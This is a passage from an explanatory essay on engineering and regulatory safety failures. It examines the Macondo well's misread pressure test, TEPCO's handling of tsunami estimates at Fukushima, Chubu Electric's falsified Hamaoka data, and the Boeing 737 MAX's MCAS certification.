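Something had probably blocked the kill line, or someone had left a valve closed. The blockage may have been the thick fluid that separated the mud from the seawater. BP had made this fluid from leftover material designed to plug leaks, because using the material in the well meant BP didn't have to dispose of it as hazardous waste. However, workers who later cut the kill line found no blockage where they cut it.

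The crew kept replacing mud with seawater, and BP calculated that oil and gas began to enter the well at about 8:52 pm. The rig exploded about an hour later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reports 11 dead and 17 injured. Anderson was among the dead. Transocean disputes the BP witnesses' account of the discussion.

### Why nobody had defined a pass

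US regulations did not require negative pressure tests, and the industry had no standard way to run them. BP required them in some circumstances but left the method to each rig's team. Transocean had no set procedure either and expected its crews to learn the test on the job.

BP's engineers rewrote the plan for leaving the well several times without adding the expected pressures or steps to take if the test failed. The final instructions contained little more than a direction to conduct the test. Kaluza later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails."

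Around midday the crew had run a different test that did have a pass mark. They raised the pressure in the well to 2,700 psi, and regulations allowed it to fall by no more than 10% in 30 minutes. The well passed, but a plug above the cement held the pressure, so the result was no evidence that the cement was sound.

### When a bad result deserves a second look

After seeing their test results, Merck and the people on the rig each adopted an explanation that let them continue, and neither group tested its explanation first. NASA had similarly accepted eroded seals on the Space Shuttle, and the maker of the Therac-25 had denied that its machine could have caused patients' burns.

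The naproxen theory had a plausible biological basis and may have been partly true, whereas the bladder effect had no support. Merck also had years to check its theory and billions of dollars in sales at stake, while the men on the rig had a few hours and their own lives depended on the answer. Berman argues from internal emails that Merck knew of the risk and hid it. The men on the rig had no reason to deceive themselves about an imminent explosion, so their case shows that people can explain away a bad result in good faith.

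It is often right to doubt a bad test result, because instruments fail and chance produces unusual readings. The crew were right to suspect the leaking ring. If the leak had been the whole problem, the pressure would have stayed at zero after they tightened the ring. They checked, and the pressure rose again, so they should have concluded that something else was also wrong.

Merck's explanation could also be checked. If it was right, patients on Vioxx would have no more heart attacks than patients on placebo, and patients on naproxen would have far fewer. Merck could have designed a trial to check this, but it learned the answer from a study of colon growths. On the rig, the crew could have flushed out the thick fluid and repeated the test with both pipes open, or asked engineers on shore whether the bladder effect was real.

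Explaining away failures can ruin a good test. In the earlier example, only 5% of unsafe products passed the inspector's strong test, so a product that passed had about a 95% chance of being safe. If the inspector explains away four out of five failures, 81% of unsafe products pass, and a product that passes has only a 55% chance of being safe.

### What criteria set in advance could have changed

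Under a written rule that the test fails if pressure rises in either the drill pipe or the kill line, the Macondo well would have failed three times before the crew turned to the kill line. The rule would have had to mention pressure in both pipes. Kaluza, Vidrine and one of BP's engineers all described a pass only as no flow. If BP had made no flow the written standard in advance and applied it to the kill line, as its permit specified, the well would have passed.

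BP set a poor criterion in advance for judging the cement. Five days before the explosion, an engineer wrote that the cement job would count as successful if, while pumping, the crew saw either some fluid returning to the surface or a rise in pressure as the cement moved into place. The crew saw both. BP therefore sent home a team of specialists who were waiting on the rig to inspect the cement, which saved about eight hours. BP's own investigators later concluded that these signs were not a proven way to evaluate cement.

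According to Karha and Topol, Merck had not defined heart problems in advance for VIGOR or set up a process for judging them. If it had agreed with the FDA beforehand that any significant excess of heart attacks would go on the label at once and lead to a placebo-controlled trial, doctors might have had a warning in 2000 instead of 2002. The rule would not have shown which drug was responsible, but patients could have learned of the risk before that was known.

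A criterion also needs someone to enforce it. Neither BP nor Transocean required staff on the rig to report the test result to shore. A call might have helped but would not have guaranteed a different decision. Shortly before 9 pm, Vidrine told Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, that there had been a problem with the test but they had resolved it. Hafle had the well's data on his screen and could have looked up the pressures. The Chief Counsel's team found no sign that he pursued the matter.

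## Fukushima and the tsunami its design did not allow for

In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's licence assumed a maximum of 3.1 metres. TEPCO set the result aside for further study, rather than finding a harmless explanation for it as Merck and the crew at the Macondo well had done with their bad results. On 11 March 2011, before the study was finished, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake set off a tsunami that flooded the plant to a height of about 15.5 metres. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

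### What a design basis covers

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events that its engineers build it to withstand. The safety equipment has to work in each of these events, even if one component fails. This requirement does not cover larger events, which the plant's owner and regulator have judged too unlikely to design for.

Slightly exceeding the design basis can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the hazard. The 2011 earthquake shook Reactor 2 about 26% harder than its design allowed for, yet *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found no serious damage from the shaking. Japanese engineers had used several methods to calculate how strong buildings needed to be, and had used the highest result. Flood damage, by contrast, can jump with a small rise in water level, which engineers call a cliff edge. Water that stops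 just below a doorway does no harm, but slightly deeper water can fill the basement.

TEPCO placed the plant's seawater pumps 4 metres above the reference sea level and the main buildings of Reactors 1 to 4 at 10 metres. It chose the 10-metre height mainly to reduce the cost of pumping cooling water uphill.

### How one flood disabled the backups

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling systems still need power. The earthquake cut every power line to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later.

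Reactors 1 to 4 had two generators each. Six of the eight were in basements, which flooded. TEPCO had installed the other two in the 1990s, at ground level and with air cooling, so they did not depend on the seawater pumps. The flood did not damage these two, but it soaked their switchboards in the basement below, so the generators could not deliver power. The flood also ruined the seawater pumps and the batteries of Reactors 1, 2 and 4. The batteries of Reactor 3 were slightly higher up and lasted about 30 hours.

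The IAEA found that the backup power formally met its requirements, but that nobody had properly examined how a single event such as a flood could disable several parts of it at once. At Reactor 6, an air-cooled generator and some switchboards survived, and the generator kept Reactors 5 and 6 safe.

### The assumed height, from 1966 to 2009

| Year | Height at the plant | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Water level at a port 50 km away during the 1960 tsunami from Chile |
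| 2002 | 5.7 m | Simulations based on past earthquakes near Japan |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Trial calculation with an earthquake like that of 1896, moved to the sea off Fukushima |
| 2008–2009 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Trial calculation with an estimate of the earthquake of 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data |

TEPCO used the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' 2002 method to run 145 simulations that varied the position and angle of the fault. The worst case was a slightly stronger version of a 1938 earthquake. But the method assumed that great earthquakes would happen only where they had happened before, and there was no record of one in the deep trench off Fukushima.

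That record covered only about four centuries. By the rule of three, 400 years without a great earthquake can rule out only rates higher than about one every 130 years. If such earthquakes struck at random once every 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record would have a 67% chance of containing none. International practice was to consider events as rare as one in 10,000 years.

TEPCO raised its pump motors to protect them against the newly estimated tsunami heights of 5.7 and 6.1 metres. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew of these estimates but never formally reviewed them, and 3.1 metres remained the official figure until the accident.

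### Evidence of larger tsunamis

In July 2002 a government research body published a long-term earthquake assessment. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, and produce an unusually large tsunami. The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki defended this view, arguing that the historical record was too short to exempt any stretch of the coast.

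The government's disaster council rejected this scenario for its own planning in 2006, although many members of its expert panel had wanted to include areas without past earthquakes. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the government's inquiry into the accident, describes the dispute. Officials told the inquiry that the council's choice would create legal duties to prepare, so the council needed persuasive grounds.

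Researchers also found layers of sediment from huge tsunamis that had struck the region about once every 1,000 years, most recently in 869. TEPCO dug five boreholes near its two Fukushima plants. It found tsunami deposits in the two northern ones but not in the three southern ones, and decided that the findings did not fully match the proposed model of the 869 earthquake. A trial calculation based on that model produced a tsunami that would have flooded the seawater pumps but not reached the main buildings.

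TEPCO based its figure of 15.7 metres on the 2002 assessment. The assessment did not describe the fault in detail, so TEPCO used the details of an 1896 earthquake farther north. The result was very close to the height of the 2011 flood, partly by luck. The real earthquake released about 11 times as much energy as the one in the calculation, and several waves happened to reach the plant almost together and reinforce one another.

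### What TEPCO decided and when it told the regulator

TEPCO's engineers showed the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, in June 2008. In July he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. TEPCO set up an internal working group on tsunamis in August 2010, but took no interim measures against the higher estimates. The company pointed out that there was no record of a great earthquake off Fukushima, that the whole industry used the Society's method, and that the disaster council had also left out the scenario.

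In 2006, NISA ordered companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but it did not specifically request the tsunami part of the recheck, which was not due until 2016. In February 2011, it let Reactor 1 run for another ten years without requiring a new tsunami review.

On 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked the science ministry to change a draft of the updated earthquake assessment, because the text seemed to suggest that earthquakes like the one in 869 had happened often. The ministry agreed to consider clearer wording. TEPCO reported its 2008 calculations to NISA on 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

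TEPCO's reasons justify doubt about the 15.7-metre figure, but they are weaker grounds for doing nothing. Suppose someone gave the 2002 assessment only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and thought that such an earthquake would strike off Fukushima once every 1,000 years if it was right. The combined chance would be 1 in 10,000 per year, about the level that plants should consider under international practice. TEPCO could also have made rooms watertight or moved switchboards while the experts argued.

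### Why a long blackout was left out

Japan's safety guidelines required a plant to survive a total loss of mains and generator power for only about 30 minutes. In 1988 the United States began to require several hours, depending on the plant. A Japanese working group reviewed Japan's rule and found it adequate in June 1993. It argued that Japan's power lines and generators were very reliable, and that the plants could in practice last at least five hours.

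Officials had asked the power companies to explain in writing why 30 minutes was enough. Kansai Electric replied that it could not firmly justify the number. TEPCO replied that the rule was acceptable as long as safety margins did not shrink, and the reasoning in the final report closely resembled TEPCO's. The government inquiry called it inappropriate for a regulatory body to ask companies to write such material.

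The working group did not discuss blackouts caused by natural disasters, even though an earthquake can cut the power lines just before its tsunami floods the generators. The American rule did not cover earthquakes or floods either, so this was not only a Japanese mistake.

### The "safety myth"

Many people in Japan's nuclear industry and government believed, or at least told the public, that a severe accident could not happen. Critics later called this the "safety myth". In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, wrote that severe accidents were so unlikely that they "could not occur from an engineering viewpoint". It left preparations for them to the companies. The risk calculations behind this statement covered equipment failures and human errors inside the plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis.

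The myth made improvements harder to propose. NISA's head, Nobuaki Terasaka, told the government inquiry that when local people asked whether a plant was safe, officials replied that of course it was. When officials then explained that some risk remained, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power complained. According to the IAEA, NISA rejected proposals to improve emergency planning partly because it had already told citizens that a major accident would not happen.

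### Capture, outdated methods or honest disagreement

Japan's parliament appointed its own commission, NAIIC (2012). According to NEI Magazine's *a manmade accident*, the commission concluded that NISA had in effect let TEPCO regulate itself, and called this "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports that the commission also found that TEPCO had known since 2006 that a flood could cause a total blackout.

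The companies' part in the blackout review is good evidence of capture. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But some of NISA's failures could have come from weakness. Its staff changed jobs every two or three years, which made it hard to build expertise, and according to Japanese reports it had no power to impose new requirements on existing plants. Capture of the regulator also does not explain why the disaster council, whose job was to protect the public from earthquakes, left out the same scenario.

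*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Carnegie Endowment, 2012), by James Acton and Mark Hibbs, puts more weight on outdated methods. By the 1970s, international practice was to assume an earthquake stronger than any on record, as close to the plant as was plausible. Where local records were short, analysts were supposed to look at similar regions elsewhere. Chile and Alaska, also on the Pacific rim, had earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 and 9.2 in the 1960s. The IAEA calculates that a cautious approach of this kind would have predicted a tsunami close to the one in 2011. Because warnings are easier to recognise with hindsight, Acton and Hibbs say only that better methods might have revealed the danger.

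Seismologists also had real disagreements. Many thought that magnitude 9 earthquakes needed a young, light tectonic plate like the one off Chile, and they did not expect an earthquake that large off Japan. They were divided about the smaller earthquake in the 2002 assessment, which was large enough to produce the 15.7-metre result. This disagreement explains why nobody predicted the actual earthquake. It does not explain why TEPCO left the plant unprotected against a tsunami that some leading experts thought possible, in effect requiring those who warned of the danger to prove it.

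### Plants that stayed safe

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, belongs to another company, Tohoku Electric. Its 1970 permit was based on an assumed tsunami height of only 2 to 3 metres, but the company built the plant on ground 14.8 metres high. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres there, and the reactors shut down safely.

Tohoku Electric had the same regulator as TEPCO and access to the same science, so neither the regulator nor the science made the disaster inevitable. But Tohoku Electric had more reason for caution, because Onagawa's V-shaped bays amplify tsunamis and the coast to the north had a long record of very high ones. Onagawa's narrow escape is better evidence for generous margins than for Tohoku Electric's methods of estimating tsunamis.

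Modest improvements protected part of the emergency power supply at the Tokai-2 plant, south of Fukushima. Its owner had recently built a wall around the seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami scenario. Workers had not finished sealing one of the two pump pits when the tsunami came. That pit flooded, and the plant lost one emergency generator. The other pit stayed dry, so two more generators kept running. The tsunami was much lower at Tokai-2, so the same wall would not have saved Fukushima Daiichi.

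### The court rulings on TEPCO's executives

Three former executives, including Muto, stood trial for professional negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, finding that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. One of the three later died, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and the other executive in March 2025.

In 2022, the same district court took nearly the opposite view in a separate lawsuit by shareholders. It considered the assessment reliable enough to require action, found that watertight doors and similar measures might have prevented the disaster, and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the danger clearly enough.

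These final outcomes support TEPCO's claim that the evidence in 2008 was uncertain. They are much weaker evidence that the plant was safe enough, because the courts had to decide whether particular people had broken a legal duty. A regulator can require a seawall without proving that failing to build it would be negligent.

### The new regulator and the Hamaoka data

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Preparations for severe accidents became compulsory, and the new authority can make existing plants meet new standards. Every reactor had to pass a fresh review before restarting, and 15 had resumed operation by September 2026.

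*Final Report by Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a private commission's review of these reforms ten years after the accident, criticises what it calls "homework" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and companies concentrate on completing them. A company that works this way has little reason to look for dangers the regulator has not asked about.

Chubu Electric misled Japan's nuclear regulator about how it estimated the earthquake shaking that its Hamaoka plant might face. The plant stands in an area where experts expect a very large earthquake. Chubu said it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average, but employees had first picked the set they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

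Suppose the peak shaking in 100 simulations averages 800 units, and a company prefers a mild wave that peaks at 600. If the company shows the regulator that wave with 19 others whose peaks average about 600, the mild wave looks typical. A reviewer who checks only those 20 waves will find no error.

A committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021. Managers had also harshly reprimanded the application team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026).

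The authority suspended its review in December 2025, after a whistleblower's tip led to an investigation. Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. Xinhua (December 2026), citing Japanese media, reports that the authority's staff have put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty is likely by the end of the year. The reactors have not run since 2011, so nobody relied on the false data to operate them. But the authority had been reviewing the applications for more than ten years and learned of the fraud only from an insider.

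## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification delegated to the maker

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Like Japan's regulator at Hamaoka, the FAA depended on the company it regulated for much of what it knew. It had also authorised Boeing employees to check most of the design on its behalf, which regulators call delegation.

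### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new version of the Airbus A320, and gave it more efficient engines with larger fans. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), at some speeds these engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft already had a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

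Boeing's solution included new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

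The MAX had an angle sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker had more safeguards. It used two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the controls.

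### One faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches.

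A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back hard on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the stabilizer's power back on. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing 157 people.

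### How Boeing classified a malfunction

The FAA's severity ranking has four classes, and aircraft makers assign each possible failure to one of them.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Can be more than once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Major | Reduced control or backup, or much more work for the crew | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
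| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a small number of people | About once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours |

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category that did not require a second sensor. If Boeing had classed it as "catastrophic", the FAA would generally not have let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

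The "major" classification depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the movement, counter it at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, including that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots had one clear problem to solve instead of several confusing ones. Like De Havilland's fatigue test, the simulator test differed from real use in a way that made a good result more likely.

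The NTSB found that pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described this as a gap between the assumptions used to certify the plane and what happened, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

### The ten-second test

Boeing had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Between 2015 and 2018, six internal Boeing documents recorded that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but that taking more than ten seconds could be catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and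 Boeing replied that no rule required it to.

One slow response does not show how often pilots would react too slowly, but even a small share of slow crews would make the system too dangerous. Suppose MCAS malfunctions once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the "major" class allows. If one crew in 100 reacts too slowly, there will be a crash every 10 million hours on average, which is 100 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could react too slowly. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 simulated malfunctions in which no crew was too slow.

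On earlier Boeing aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS overrode this protection. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the specialist blog Satcom Guru, argues that an MCAS malfunction should therefore have been classed as "hazardous".

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

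Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, was one of two managers who approved the change on 30 March 2016. He later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the danger. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the new version in a simulator and Boeing kept the same hazard class. The committee found that Boeing had not redone its analysis of single and multiple failures. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could have tested how pilots handled the stronger movement without reexamining what might trigger it.

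Boeing says it told the FAA about the expansion of MCAS many times and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. But JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the change. Information about MCAS was also split among separate groups within the FAA, so few people there had all of it. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 papers on special issues with the MAX's design, but none was specifically about MCAS. According to the review, such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' normal controls.

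### A new version of a 1967 aircraft

The FAA approved the MAX as a derivative, a new version of an aircraft it had already certified. It had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative. As with medical devices that resemble earlier ones, this route reduces the work of approval but can preserve old weaknesses.

Since 1982, new types of airliner have commonly had a central crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. Such a system might have reduced the confusion on the two flights that crashed.

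The MAX's similarity to earlier 737s also made it easier to sell, because airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly it without simulator training. In 2011 Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

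In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", and agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. That was technically accurate, but no commercial aircraft had used MCAS before.

Hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer training without a simulator, and estimated that it would take about two hours.

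Boeing's chief executive later defended leaving MCAS out of the manuals, saying they should contain only what pilots need to fly the aircraft. This is a reasonable principle, and the crew on the first Lion Air flight saved the aircraft with the ordinary runaway procedure. But Indonesian investigators pointed out that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the speed trim system.

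### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked this work and were supposed to put the FAA's interests first. The FAA had kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of the first in late 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version.

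Some representatives did ask the right questions. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month, another Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

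At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation also delayed a repair. In August 2017, Boeing learned that a warning meant to alert pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The warning was part of the certified design, although the FAA did not consider it necessary for safety. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the first crash.

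### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how a faulty sensor could affect the stabilizer and to instruct them to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft of the order. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a change to MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. Steve Dickson, who later headed the FAA, said the agency made the estimate to help decide how quickly to require the change, according to FlightGlobal. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA maintained that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

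The FAA had some reason to think it had time, because most of the 15 projected crashes would have been many years away. If they were spread evenly over 40 years, the chance of at least one in the 132 days between the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes would be about 13%. The true figure would be lower, since the fleet was still small. So either the second crash was very bad luck or the FAA had underestimated the risk.

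The FAA also received new warning signs that December, when Boeing acknowledged that it had never simulated the combined effects of the failures that could trigger MCAS. Boeing had not analysed the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other, because it considered that sequence extremely improbable. In a draft review the following February, the FAA found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied about MCAS but no violation of its rules.

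Once the MAX was in service, the FAA in effect waited for proof of danger, as the regulator had with Vioxx. It grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Concealment, delegation or pilots

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". The 2013 plan to play down MCAS and the unreported simulator result support the accusation. Boeing answers that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS from regulators, and could not tell whether leaving MCAS out of the manuals was deception or poor judgement. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Concealment also does not explain why some of Boeing's own engineers wrongly believed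 that MCAS would shut down if a sensor failed.

Delegation helps explain why engineers' doubts stayed inside Boeing. It explains the "major" hazard classification less well, because the FAA's own guidance allowed Boeing's assumptions about pilots. FAA engineers doing the same work might well have accepted the same assumptions.

Others blame the airlines and pilots. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016, and the mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair were actually of a different aircraft. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, but the other three pilots in the two crashes had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. Better maintenance or quicker reactions could have prevented at least one crash, but that does not justify the certification, because airlines worldwide were going to fly the MAX with crews of varying skill.

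Supporters of delegation argue that it is unavoidable, because no regulator could employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and the maker's engineers know the design best. They also cite the very good safety record of airliners certified this way. That record is evidence that delegation can work, but it does not show which checks are safe to delegate. Most delegated work concerns familiar equipment, whereas MCAS was new to commercial aircraft and its safety depended on an untested assumption about people. JATR took no position on delegation in general, but recommended reviewing whether the system's bureaucracy hindered communication between Boeing and the FAA.

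### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to postpone prosecution. In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud.

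The Justice Department nevertheless agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute Boeing. Fortune (2025) reports that the company agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

Victims' families challenged the 2021 and 2025 agreements and lost in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court ruled on 31 March that the Justice Department had not violated the families' right to be consulted about the 2025 agreement, and that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing had already broken it. It also held that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch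 to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). In April, the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

### Redesign, reform and the last MAX models

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, and pilots must train in a simulator. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022) records that an expert board accepted Boeing's revised safety analysis. The board also asked Boeing to explain an error in its fault tree for another stabilizer failure.

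A law passed in December 2020 requires aircraft makers to tell the FAA about any system that can take over a safety-critical function without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each of the makers' employees who act on its behalf. Congress set a December 2022 deadline for certifying aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system, but then exempted the two MAX models not yet certified. In return, it required further safety features, including an additional check on the angle of attack.

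The FAA certified the smallest model, the MAX 7, in August 2026, according to Werner's *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification* (2026). It approved the largest, the MAX 10, in October. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that this approval triggers the new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027.

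## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Six years before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing had a simulator result that pointed to the plane's weakness. In the other major cases, too, someone had some warning before the worst of the harm.

| Case | Did the tests cover the failure mode? | Warning beforehand | Who held it | Who paid for the checking | When the harm became visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
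| Comet | Yes, on an unrepresentative cabin | Earlier overloading of the test section | De Havilland | De Havilland, for its own test | 20 months after entering service |
| Thalidomide | No | Nerve damage, from 1959 | Grünenthal | Grünenthal | Four years after launch |
| Leaded petrol | Only rapid poisoning | Refinery workers' deaths in 1924 | Companies and government | Mostly the industry | In about a year for workers, decades for the public |
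| Three Mile Island | Yes, in a risk calculation | A complaint that regulators neglected small leaks | The regulator | The government | Four years after the risk study |
| Therac-25 | No | A physicist's question after the first overdose | AECL and a hospital | AECL | Ten months after the first overdose |
| Challenger | Yes | Eroded O-rings | NASA and Thiokol | NASA | On the 25th flight |
| Mortgage CDOs | Yes, with too low a correlation | A much higher estimate of the correlation | Specialists at one rating agency | The banks that created them | Within four years of issue |
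| Vioxx | Yes | Five times as many heart attacks as on naproxen | Merck, then the FDA | Merck | Five years after approval |
| Macondo | Yes | Three rises in pressure | Staff on the rig | BP and Transocean | Two hours after the test |
| Fukushima | Not until 2008 | A trial calculation of 15.7 metres | TEPCO | TEPCO, for the calculations | 45 years after the first estimate |
| 737 MAX | Only in part | The ten-second simulator test | Boeing | Boeing | 19 months after certification |

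Government bodies reviewed several of these products, but they relied mostly on tests and calculations that the maker had paid for.

### Causes that recur

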